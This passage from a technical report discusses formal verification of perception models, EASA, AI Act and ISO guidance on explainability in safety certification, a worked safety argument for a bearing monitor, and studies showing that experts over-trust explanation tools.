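Another approach places an image generator in front of the network. In the vehicle-distance problems, the generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture, and the verifier checks that the network's estimate stays close to the supplied distance. This rule is closer to what engineers want, and it involves only five inputs. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply in fog if the generator never produces foggy images.

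A third set of problems uses a formula for how each pixel changes when a camera moves through a mapped room. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The formula gives each pixel its own range of values, so the ranges also include many images that no camera position could produce. Larger movements would widen the ranges, and the network might fail on one of these impossible images.

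Engineers can often specify what the rest of the system needs from perception, even if they cannot specify the images. In the earlier example of the car and the lorry, the controller brakes to stop within the estimated distance minus 2 metres. If the model never overestimates the distance by more than 1 metre, that stopping distance is at most the true distance minus 1 metre. The controller therefore always brakes hard enough to stop at least 1 metre from the lorry, provided that the brakes deliver what it commands and that it brakes fully once the estimate falls to 2 metres. This proof holds even if the error varies during braking. Engineers still have to test how often the vision model exceeds the 1-metre limit on real roads.

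## Presenting explanations to regulators and in a safety case

An authority's reviewers can trace each requirement for hand-written software to lines of code, but a learned model has no such lines. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) called the link between a learned model's requirements and its implementation "statistical rather than deterministic" (quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). They also examined whether explanations could fill some of the resulting gaps. Authorities now ask for explanations, but they say little about how to show that an explanation is correct.

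### What EASA asks for

In Concept Paper Issue 2, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2024) sets out its expectations and distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need to understand the model in detail. Operational explainability is for end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need to know why the system produced a particular result and whether to act on it.

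The need for operational explainability depends on how much authority the system has. A system that only improves a traffic display just has to meet the existing rules for interfaces. One that recommends a diversion airport has to show the reasons for its recommendation, because the pilot makes the decision. A fully autonomous system has no end user who needs an explanation. EASA expects all three to need development explainability.

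Issue 2 contains 19 objectives on explainability.

| Objectives | Audience | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Developers, authorities, investigators | List who needs explanations and why, and document the methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 to EXP-08 | Developers, authorities, investigators | Make the system report its confidence, check inputs and outputs against their limits, and record the results |
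| EXP-09 | Developers, authorities, investigators | Record the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-10 to EXP-16 | End users | Provide clear and relevant explanations, with suitable detail and at a suitable time |
| EXP-17 | End users | Ensure that each explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | End users | Train users to respond to the monitoring, and warn them of unsafe operating conditions |

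For EXP-02, EASA names three goals that explanations should support: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting remaining bias, and showing the absence of unintended behaviour. Attributions can help with the first two, but they can't show the absence of unintended behaviour on their own, since it may occur on inputs that nobody has explained.

EXP-17 is the objective closest to fidelity, but Issue 2 suggests no way of meeting it, and it applies only to explanations for end users. Under EXP-03, the applicant should identify and document methods that satisfy the needs of developers and investigators, but the objective doesn't name a test of whether the explanations match the model. An applicant could therefore address every objective and still have tested fidelity poorly. The checks described earlier, such as randomizing the weights and planting a known defect, would reasonably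 fill this gap.

Under EXP-09, the recorded data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. If a monitor reads 60 values per sensor, one for each second, a recorder that stores one value every ten seconds keeps only six of them. Investigators could then see the alarm but not recompute its explanation. To recompute it, they also need the exact model version and the replacement data, which the manufacturer has to archive because no flight recorder stores them.

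The timing of an explanation matters more for pilots than for investigators. EASA notes that a real-time explanation may not help in a time-critical situation. But if a system is about to lower the undercarriage, the crew should know beforehand, because lowering it affects how the aircraft flies.

The document treats explanations as an addition to ordinary assurance. EASA considers explainability impractical unless the applicant has first established confidence in the model's performance and intended behaviour. Testing alone can't fully provide that confidence, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also argues.

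### From guidance to proposed rules

Issue 2 is guidance, and EASA states that it is neither definitive nor detailed. It can still matter a great deal to an applicant, because EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

Two later documents changed the legal form and the scope.

| | Concept Paper Issue 2 | NPA 2025-07 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 |
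|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | 10 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Form | Guidance | Proposed specifications, with means of compliance and guidance | Draft guidance |
| Systems covered | Those that assist people or act under their oversight | The same | Also advanced automation, with the person remote or absent |
| Techniques | Machine learning, including deep learning | A general framework, with machine learning as the main concern | Also reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

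EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems have to be applied to aviation through aviation rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency describes explainability for operators as a key element of the proposal. It also says that the proposal initially limits how critical a machine-learning system may be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The restriction on learning in service makes explanations more useful as evidence, because an explanation of a model that keeps changing would soon be out of date.

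Proposed Issue 3 extends the framework to the learned controllers discussed in earlier sections. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The NPA does not automatically include this wider scope, so an applicant with a controller trained by reinforcement learning has only draft guidance to work from.

None of this is binding aviation law yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, announced for 2026 in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026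 as the target date for the industry standard ED-324. Because these steps are unfinished, aviation will very probably end 2026 without binding rules of its own on explanations.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that systems whose processing people cannot understand or trace are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. A post-hoc explanation might not satisfy this demand, because the model itself remains as hard to follow.

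### Standards and the AI Act

ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international technical specification on explainability, is mainly a guide to available methods. Its stated purpose is to describe approaches that can meet different stakeholders' aims, with guidance on when each applies (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers the whole life of a system, including verification and validation, and characterises explanations by properties such as scope, completeness and depth. An engineer can use it to describe an explanation in standard terms, but following it doesn't establish that the explanation is correct.

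ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and builds on the car industry's existing safety standards. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, verify them, and support the result with an assurance argument. Explanations can be part of the evidence for that argument. Following the document is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

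The AI Act is binding, and its Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method, or set a minimum fidelity. Authorities get their evidence mainly from the technical documentation required by Article 11, which must include test reports.

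These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. A learned monitor used as a safety component in a water plant could therefore fall under Article 13 from December 2027. The second date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For aircraft and cars, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the laws for those sectors.

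| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it means for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 of the AI Act | Law, with duties that apply later | Users must be able to interpret the output |
| EASA special conditions | Binding on the project concerned | Depends on the conditions set |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance | Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-19 |
| NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3 | Proposals | May still change |
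| ISO/IEC TS 6254 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Methods and the structure of an argument |

### A small safety argument

A safety case needs a falsifiable claim. "The model is explainable" is too vague, because a system can be explainable and dangerous. Assurance Platform's case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* has explainability as its assurance goal, which makes sense for a system whose users need explanations. A safety argument also needs claims about what the model will or won't do.

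*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building a safety argument: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. In each stage, developers produce evidence to support part of the argument.

In the earlier bearing monitor example, all the training recordings of faulty bearings came from a bench with electrical interference. The team has retrained the monitor with interference in both healthy and faulty recordings, and wants to show that it no longer needs the interference to recognise a fault. The numbers in this example are invented.

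| Part of the argument | Content | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Monitor version 3.2, one type of bearing, normal plant loads | Scoping |
| Claim | Without bench interference, the monitor misses fewer than 5% of dangerous faults | Safety requirements |
| Explanation result | In 400 fault alarms, the interference band never receives more than 2% of the attribution | Model learning |
| Evidence of fidelity | With the same settings, the explanation exposes the defect in 19 of 20 monitors deliberately trained to rely on interference | Model learning |
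| Remaining doubt | A small share doesn't rule out a large effect elsewhere, and the monitor may rely on another feature of the bench | Model learning |
| Independent test | The monitor catches the fault in all 60 damaged bearings from the plant, none of which the team used in development | Model verification |

The last row of the table provides the evidence for the claim. If the 60 bearings are a fair sample, the team can be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than 4.9% of such faults. This conclusion does not depend on the explanation, which could not establish the miss rate on its own. It does depend on keeping the 60 bearings out of development, which is part of data management. At the deployment stage, engineers have to check that loads and bearing types in service still match the context.

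A proof could support a narrower claim about interference at one frequency. Engineers can write such interference, whatever its strength and phase, as a × sine + b × cosine, so only the two numbers a and b vary. For each of the 60 recordings, a verifier could try to prove that the alarm stays on for every a and b up to a stated limit. Successful proofs would cover every strength and phase within that limit, but only at that frequency and for those recordings.

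In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out a principle for AI-based tools that also fits explanation software well. A tool may not need qualification (a formal check that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that verification. By the same reasoning, a team that uses SHAP only to decide what to test can tolerate some errors in it, but would have to justify the program, its settings and its replacement data in far more detail if it offered a SHAP plot as proof.

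### Supporting evidence or false confidence

Vinuesa and colleagues argue for using explanations as certification evidence. They compare an explanation to a structural inspection, which shows more about a bridge than its not having collapsed so far. They want developers to check explanations against conservation laws and other known physics, and to keep a record that regulators can examine.

Inspectors know roughly how often their instruments find a crack of a given size. Explanation tools lack a comparable detection rate, and the value of a clean explanation depends on it. Suppose 20% of monitors trained on such data learn to rely on the bench, and the explanation tool wrongly reports a defect in 10% of sound monitors.

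| Defective monitors that the explanation exposes | Chance that a monitor is defective after a clean explanation |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% |

In the last row, the explanation is as likely to report a defect in a sound monitor as in a defective one, so a clean result gives no evidence that the monitor is sound. Assessors receive most explanations without any estimate of this detection rate. The team in the example has an estimate from 20 planted defects, but it covers only interference. The experiments with planted artefacts described earlier give little reason to expect the same rate for a defect that nobody suspected.

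The argument against using explanations is that people will believe them whether or not they are right, so a convincing plot may persuade an assessor to accept a weaker test. EASA lists building end users' trust as one purpose of operational explanations, but adds that an explanation that reveals a malfunction will not increase trust. In a safety case, an explanation should be able to lower confidence as easily as raise it. To ensure this, the team can include the explanation as a possible objection to the claim, stating which result would have led it to reject the model and whether that result occurred.

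On balance, explanations belong in a safety case if it reports how often the explanation tool detects the defect in question and if the safety claim doesn't depend on them. Without explanations, an assessor who sees only test results has little basis for deciding which further tests to demand.

### How experts read explanations

Studies of expert readers support the worry about false confidence. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using additive models or SHAP, then surveyed 197 more. The participants often trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. They built models for a living, so training in machine learning is not enough to ensure that someone reads explanations reliably.

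Later experiments measured people's decisions. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed some patients alone and others with a model's advice, which sometimes came with a heat map over the chest X-ray. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

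| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps should have helped clinicians notice the bias, but they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays: highlighting the relevant part of the image and showing similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. Highlighting therefore helped physicians benefit from correct advice, but it didn't make them better at resisting incorrect advice. The comparison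 doesn't show whether they would have done better with no explanation.

Safety assessors have more time than clinicians diagnosing a patient, and they can demand another test. But participants in the dog-breed study described earlier had the assessor's task of deciding whether to recommend a model, and most explanations did not lead them to reject a defective one either.

An organisation can test its assessors with a blind trial of planted defects, like the pump monitor trial described earlier. It can also ask them to predict from an explanation how the model will respond to a changed input, then run the model to check. An assessor who predicts no better than chance has not learned anything useful from the explanation, however convincing it seemed.

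### An assessor's checklist

EASA suggests that authorities decide early what expertise, documents and access they need, and what to have independently assessed. For explanations, that access should include being able to run the model on inputs the assessor chooses.

The assessor should also choose some of the samples, because a set selected by the developers may include no alarms whose explanations contradict the written expectations. If 10% of a monitor's alarms have such explanations, 30 alarms drawn at random will include at least one about 96% of the time.

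| Item | What to ask for | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier that links the explained model to the deployed one, including any compression or rounding | The team changed the model after computing the explanations |
| Replacement data | The recordings used, the operating conditions they cover, and whether replacement was independent or conditional | Software defaults, or recordings from an idle machine |
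| Samples chosen | The selection rule and the number of cases left out | Only correct outputs, or only clear examples |
| Checks run | Every fidelity check with its result, including failures, and the detection rate for planted defects | Agreement between methods is the only check |
| Expectations written beforehand | A dated list of what the model should depend on, with the result that would count as failure | The list is more recent than the first explanation |
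| Findings that led to no change | Each unexpected result, who dismissed it, and the test that justified doing so | No unexpected results at all, or dismissals based on intuition |
| Evidence that carries the claim | The independent test or proof, and the conditions it covers | The claim fails if the explanation is removed |
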